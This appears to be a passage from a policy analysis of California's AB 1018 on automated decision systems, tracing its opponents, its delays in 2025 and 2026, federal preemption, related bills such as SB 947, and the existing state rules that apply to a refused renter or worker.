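The Senate's floor analyses list 85 opponents on 22 August 2026, the same number as in September 2025, and 86 on 30 August. The California Bankers Association, California Life Sciences and the payments technology company Fiserv left the list in between. The analyses give no reason, but the last amendments had exempted drug manufacturing and the systems that financial firms use against fraud and money laundering. None of the three became a supporter. Other groups from the same industries, including mortgage bankers, credit unions and medical device makers, stayed opposed.

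Four new opponents took their place: Contra Costa and Ventura counties, an association of independent colleges, and the California Department of Insurance. The counties had a plain interest because the bill still applied to local agencies. The department's opposition is harder to explain because the bill no longer applied to state agencies.

SEIU California also stopped sponsoring the bill but continued to support it. The analysis of 22 August names the union and TechEquity Action as sponsors. The later one names only TechEquity Action and lists the union among the supporters, without giving a reason for the change.

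The number of supporters stayed at 57 throughout, but this is poor evidence that they were content with the final bill. Both analyses still quote them as saying that AB 1018 would help ensure testing for discrimination before use, a requirement that had been removed on 21 August.

### What the refused renter would have kept

Under the last version of the bill, the vendor of the tenant screening software would not have had to test it or hire an auditor. The property company could have told the renter, through a notice on its website, that it used such software, and the renter could not have opted out.

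After refusing the application, the company would have had 30 days to send the renter a description of the decision and the software's role in it. If the renter asked, the company would have had another 30 business days to disclose which characteristics it had assessed, where its information came from, which factors mattered most and whether a person had reviewed the result. It would have had to disclose the right to appeal only if the renter asked.

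If the company had more than 25 employees, the renter could have corrected an eviction filing that belonged to somebody else and appealed the refusal within 30 business days. The bill did not say when this period began. Even if it began only when the description arrived, the company could have taken all 30 business days to supply the details needed for an appeal, so a careful renter would have had to appeal before learning the reasons.

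The company then still had the same time to review the request and correct the decision, so the whole process could now last nearly five months. If the company ignored the renter, only the Attorney General could have sued it under the bill, in most cases after giving it 60 days to comply. A tenant refused by a landlord with 25 or fewer employees would have been entitled only to the notices.

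## Why the bill stopped in September 2025 and again in August 2026

Bauer-Kahan announced on Friday 12 September 2025 that she was pausing AB 1018 until the following year. The legislature was in the last hours of its 2025 session, and the bill was waiting for a vote on the Senate floor.

### Two accounts of the September hold

In its *1018 Legislative Update*, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office gave two reasons for the pause: more engagement with stakeholders and "productive conversations with the Governor's office". Bauer-Kahan said that the bill had strong support in both houses and that the pause was not a retreat. CalMatters reported that the delay would allow more time to talk to Newsom and "more than 70 opponents".

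The bill went to the inactive file on 13 September at the request of Senator Scott Wiener. A senator had to make the request because an Assembly member cannot make a motion in the Senate. The request does not mean that Wiener opposed the bill, which he had voted for in the Senate Judiciary Committee two months earlier.

Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025), published on the evening of the announcement, gave the industry a larger role, reporting that its concerns "helped scuttle" the bill. The two accounts are compatible, since many of the stakeholders Bauer-Kahan still had to win over were opponents, and "helped" allows for other causes. But Bauer-Kahan did not say that opponents had forced the decision.

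Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, one of the bill's sponsors, told CalMatters that more lobbyists had tried to kill AB 1018 in the Senate that week than she had seen for any other AI bill. She still thought the bill could have passed, and said the purpose of the pause was to work with Newsom. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, saw corporate influence behind the delay. Both supported the bill's aims. CalMatters gave no figures for the number of lobbyists or their clients' spending.

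The Senate's lists give a rough measure of the opposition's growth. The floor analyses reproduced by CalMatters list 66 opponents on 29 August 2025, compared with 85 in the September briefing. Some of the additions had already opposed the bill before August. The California Bankers Association and the state's mortgage bankers both registered their opposition in April but were missing from the August list.

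Some companies also lobbied under their own names. Epic Systems, which sells software to hospitals, joined Kaiser Permanente and a group of hospitals in urging senators to vote no, arguing that the bill would raise costs and harm patient care. The Assembly committee had cited Epic's sepsis warning tool as an example of software that worked badly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill would impose costs far outside California.

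After the hold, the Business Software Alliance told StateScoop that AB 1018 would have pushed companies into "an untested audit regime" (*California's high-risk AI bill fails to advance*, 2025). The Alliance said the bill could move forward if it matched companies' duties to their roles and left out low-risk uses. Bauer-Kahan removed the audits in August 2026, but the Alliance was still listed as an opponent nine days later.

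### Whether Newsom would have vetoed the bill

CalMatters did not report a veto threat, and Bauer-Kahan did not mention one in her statement. But she said she wanted to talk to Newsom's office, and that and Newsom's record, including his 2024 veto of SB 892, suggest that she may have feared a veto.

If she did expect a veto, holding the bill made sense, because a vetoed bill would have had to start again in committee unless two thirds of each house voted to override the governor. As a two-year bill, AB 1018 needed only a Senate floor vote and the Assembly's agreement to the Senate's changes. But holding it would also have made sense if it was short of votes, so her reason is not clear from the decision alone.

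Newsom's treatment of another bill a month later gives some idea of the risk. SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before using an automated decision system. It would also have let workers ask once a year for the data their employer used to discipline or fire them. CalMatters reported that McNerney had already weakened the bill by removing a right to appeal and a ban on predicting workers' political beliefs or emotional state.

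Newsom vetoed it anyway on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, he said he shared McNerney's concern about harmful uses but objected that the bill would impose unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools. He also wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked before adding a law.

The veto came too late to influence the hold. But both of Newsom's objections could also have applied to AB 1018, which required notices in many fields besides employment and overlapped with the same privacy rules.

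### Federal and local preemption

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium would have been a form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides or bars state law. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that month, President Donald Trump published an AI Action Plan that called for deregulation by the federal government and the states.

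CalMatters mentioned these events in its report on the hold but did not say they had influenced Bauer-Kahan, and she did not mention them in her statement. The moratorium had failed more than two months before the hold, and the bill's supporters had cited the federal retreat from AI safeguards as a reason to pass it.

Federal pressure grew while AB 1018 was on the inactive file. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that the ban might force AI models to produce false results.

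AB 1018 dealt with the same subject, so the federal government might have challenged it in court had it become law. But a president cannot override a state law by executive order, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

Congress had passed no general ban on state AI laws by the autumn of 2026, and California was still adding to its own. That September, the law firm WilmerHale described a "growing tension" in American AI governance in *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. A day later, Newsom signed a group of state AI laws, which a moral commitment by companies does not override.

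By then, opponents were also citing federal policy against AB 1018. In August 2026 OCBC, the Orange County business group, asked how the bill would interact with "evolving federal requirements" and with other states' rules. It was concerned that businesses would face a patchwork of obligations, but did not argue that federal law already barred the bill.

CalChamber demanded local preemption, which would have barred city and county rules. This would have left AB 1018 in force, whereas federal preemption could have overridden it. The coalition also wanted to restrain state agencies. It told the Assembly committee in April 2025 that agencies might get ahead of the legislature and the governor, and that such important issues should not go to "unelected officials".

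### The last ten days of the 2026 session

AB 1018 left the inactive file on 21 August 2026. The Senate amended it that day and returned it to third reading, the stage at which a house votes, on 24 August. The Senate amended the bill again on 28 August and put it back on third reading on 30 August. The session ended the next day without a Senate vote on the bill.

The last amendments left the legislature only one day to pass the bill. California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before a house can pass it, so the Senate could not have voted until Monday 31 August. The Assembly would then have had to accept more than a year of Senate amendments before midnight. This was difficult but possible, since the legislature often passes bills on the last night of a session.

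Nobody involved appears to have explained publicly why the vote did not take place. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records that the bill missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead. CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026), a list of bills it considers expensive for business, records only that AB 1018 "failed to advance".

Bauer-Kahan may have lacked the 21 votes she needed, run out of time or expected a veto. SEIU California went from sponsor to ordinary supporter in the final week, which might suggest that the union had lost enthusiasm for the weakened bill. SB 295, a bill on pricing algorithms, lost an Assembly vote by 24 to 13 in September 2025, but the Senate never held a floor vote on AB 1018, so there is no record of how many senators would have opposed it.

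AB 1018's late return cannot fully explain its failure. AB 1331, a bill to restrict workplace surveillance, went to the Senate's inactive file on the same day as AB 1018 in 2025 and came off it on the same day in 2026. Amendments on 21 August reduced AB 1331 to a rule about workplace bathrooms, and Newsom signed it. AB 1018 remained much broader after its own amendments, covering seven fields, and was amended again a week later.

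Of the 30 bills on CalChamber's list, seven are marked as signed. For six of them, amendments had first led CalChamber to remove the "cost driver" label or become neutral. The exception was a bill on farm workers' wages. CalChamber reports no such change in its entry for AB 1018, but the entry may be out of date, since it still includes a warning about fraud detection, which the final amendments exempted.

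This pattern is consistent with business opposition mattering, but does not prove that it did. Legislators may narrow a bill to win votes or satisfy the governor, and CalChamber may then soften its position because the bill has changed. CalChamber also chose which bills to put on the list.

Bauer-Kahan could not hold the bill over again because the session ended. Another attempt would need a new bill in the session that begins in December 2026. That bill would probably go to a different governor, because Newsom's final term ends in January 2027.

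### What happened to Colorado's law

EPIC had compared AB 1018 to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado had postponed that law by the time AB 1018 was held in September 2025. StateScoop reported that Colorado's legislature had moved the start date back five months, to the end of June 2026. Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189 in 2026.

These changes supported opponents' argument about a patchwork of state rules. A company that had begun preparing for Colorado's first law would have had to adjust its plans twice, and could reasonably worry that California would add a third set of requirements. The changes also suggested that a broad law on automated decisions was easier to pass than to put into practice.

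They were weaker evidence against regulating such decisions at all, because Colorado replaced its law rather than only repealing it. AB 1018 had also changed a great deal by late August 2026, so problems with Colorado's 2024 law did not necessarily apply to it.

### The workplace bill that Newsom signed

McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing that Bauer-Kahan chaired. On 21 August, the day AB 1018 returned, amendments limited SB 947 to decisions to discipline or fire workers. CalChamber removed its "cost driver" label from SB 947 but still opposed it. Newsom signed SB 947 in September.

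Under the law, as described in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. No other American state has this ban. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output. The employer must then tell the worker about the system when announcing the decision and, if the worker asks, describe the data behind it. The law also bars employers from using these systems to predict and punish workers' exercise of their legal rights.

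SB 947 is stricter than AB 1018 in one respect, because it requires a person to confirm the software's result before a decision takes effect. AB 1018 never required this, although it offered an appeal afterwards. But SB 947 does not help job applicants rejected by software, or anyone seeking a home, a loan or medical care.

The narrower scope also addressed much of Newsom's objection to SB 7. SB 947 requires a notice only when software is the main basis for a serious decision about a worker, whereas SB 7 required one before an employer began using a system. The last version of AB 1018 still required a notice before each covered decision, including those in which software only assisted a person.

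Newsom's approval of SB 947 is therefore weak evidence that he would have signed AB 1018. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, Johnson (2026) described Newsom's decisions on that year's workplace bills as a partial victory for unions. Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, a bill on AI in health care that CalChamber had opposed partly because of its disclosure requirements.

### The rules that apply without AB 1018

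California already has two sets of regulations on automated decisions, and they differ in how they treat software that assists a person. The Civil Rights Department's employment rules took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover systems that make an employment decision or "facilitate" one, a word that CalChamber fought in AB 1018. The rules confirm that an employer can break discrimination law by using biased software, and they require employers to keep relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, but the rules do not require employers to test it or to give every rejected applicant an explanation.

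The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover more fields: employment, housing, education, health care and financial services. From 1 January 2027, companies must give people notice before using automated technology for a significant decision, explain its use on request and in many cases offer an opt-out. In some cases, a company can instead offer an appeal to someone with the power to change the decision. Companies must also assess the privacy risks of using such technology.

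These rights resemble parts of AB 1018, and the opt-out goes further than the bill did after July 2025. But they apply only when technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making, which is close to the limit CalChamber wanted for AB 1018. The rules do not apply if a manager understands a score, considers it with other information and has the authority to reject it. They also do not cover public agencies, most nonprofits and many small businesses.

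The renter who was turned down after a bad screening score would gain little from either set of rules. The Civil Rights Department's regulations concern employment, and California's privacy law exempts much of the information that federal credit reporting law covers, including many tenant screening reports. Under that federal law, the landlord must tell the renter if a screening report contributed to the refusal and name the company that supplied it. The renter can then dispute an eviction filing that belongs to somebody else. The screening company generally has 30 days to investigate, but the landlord does not have to reconsider the application.
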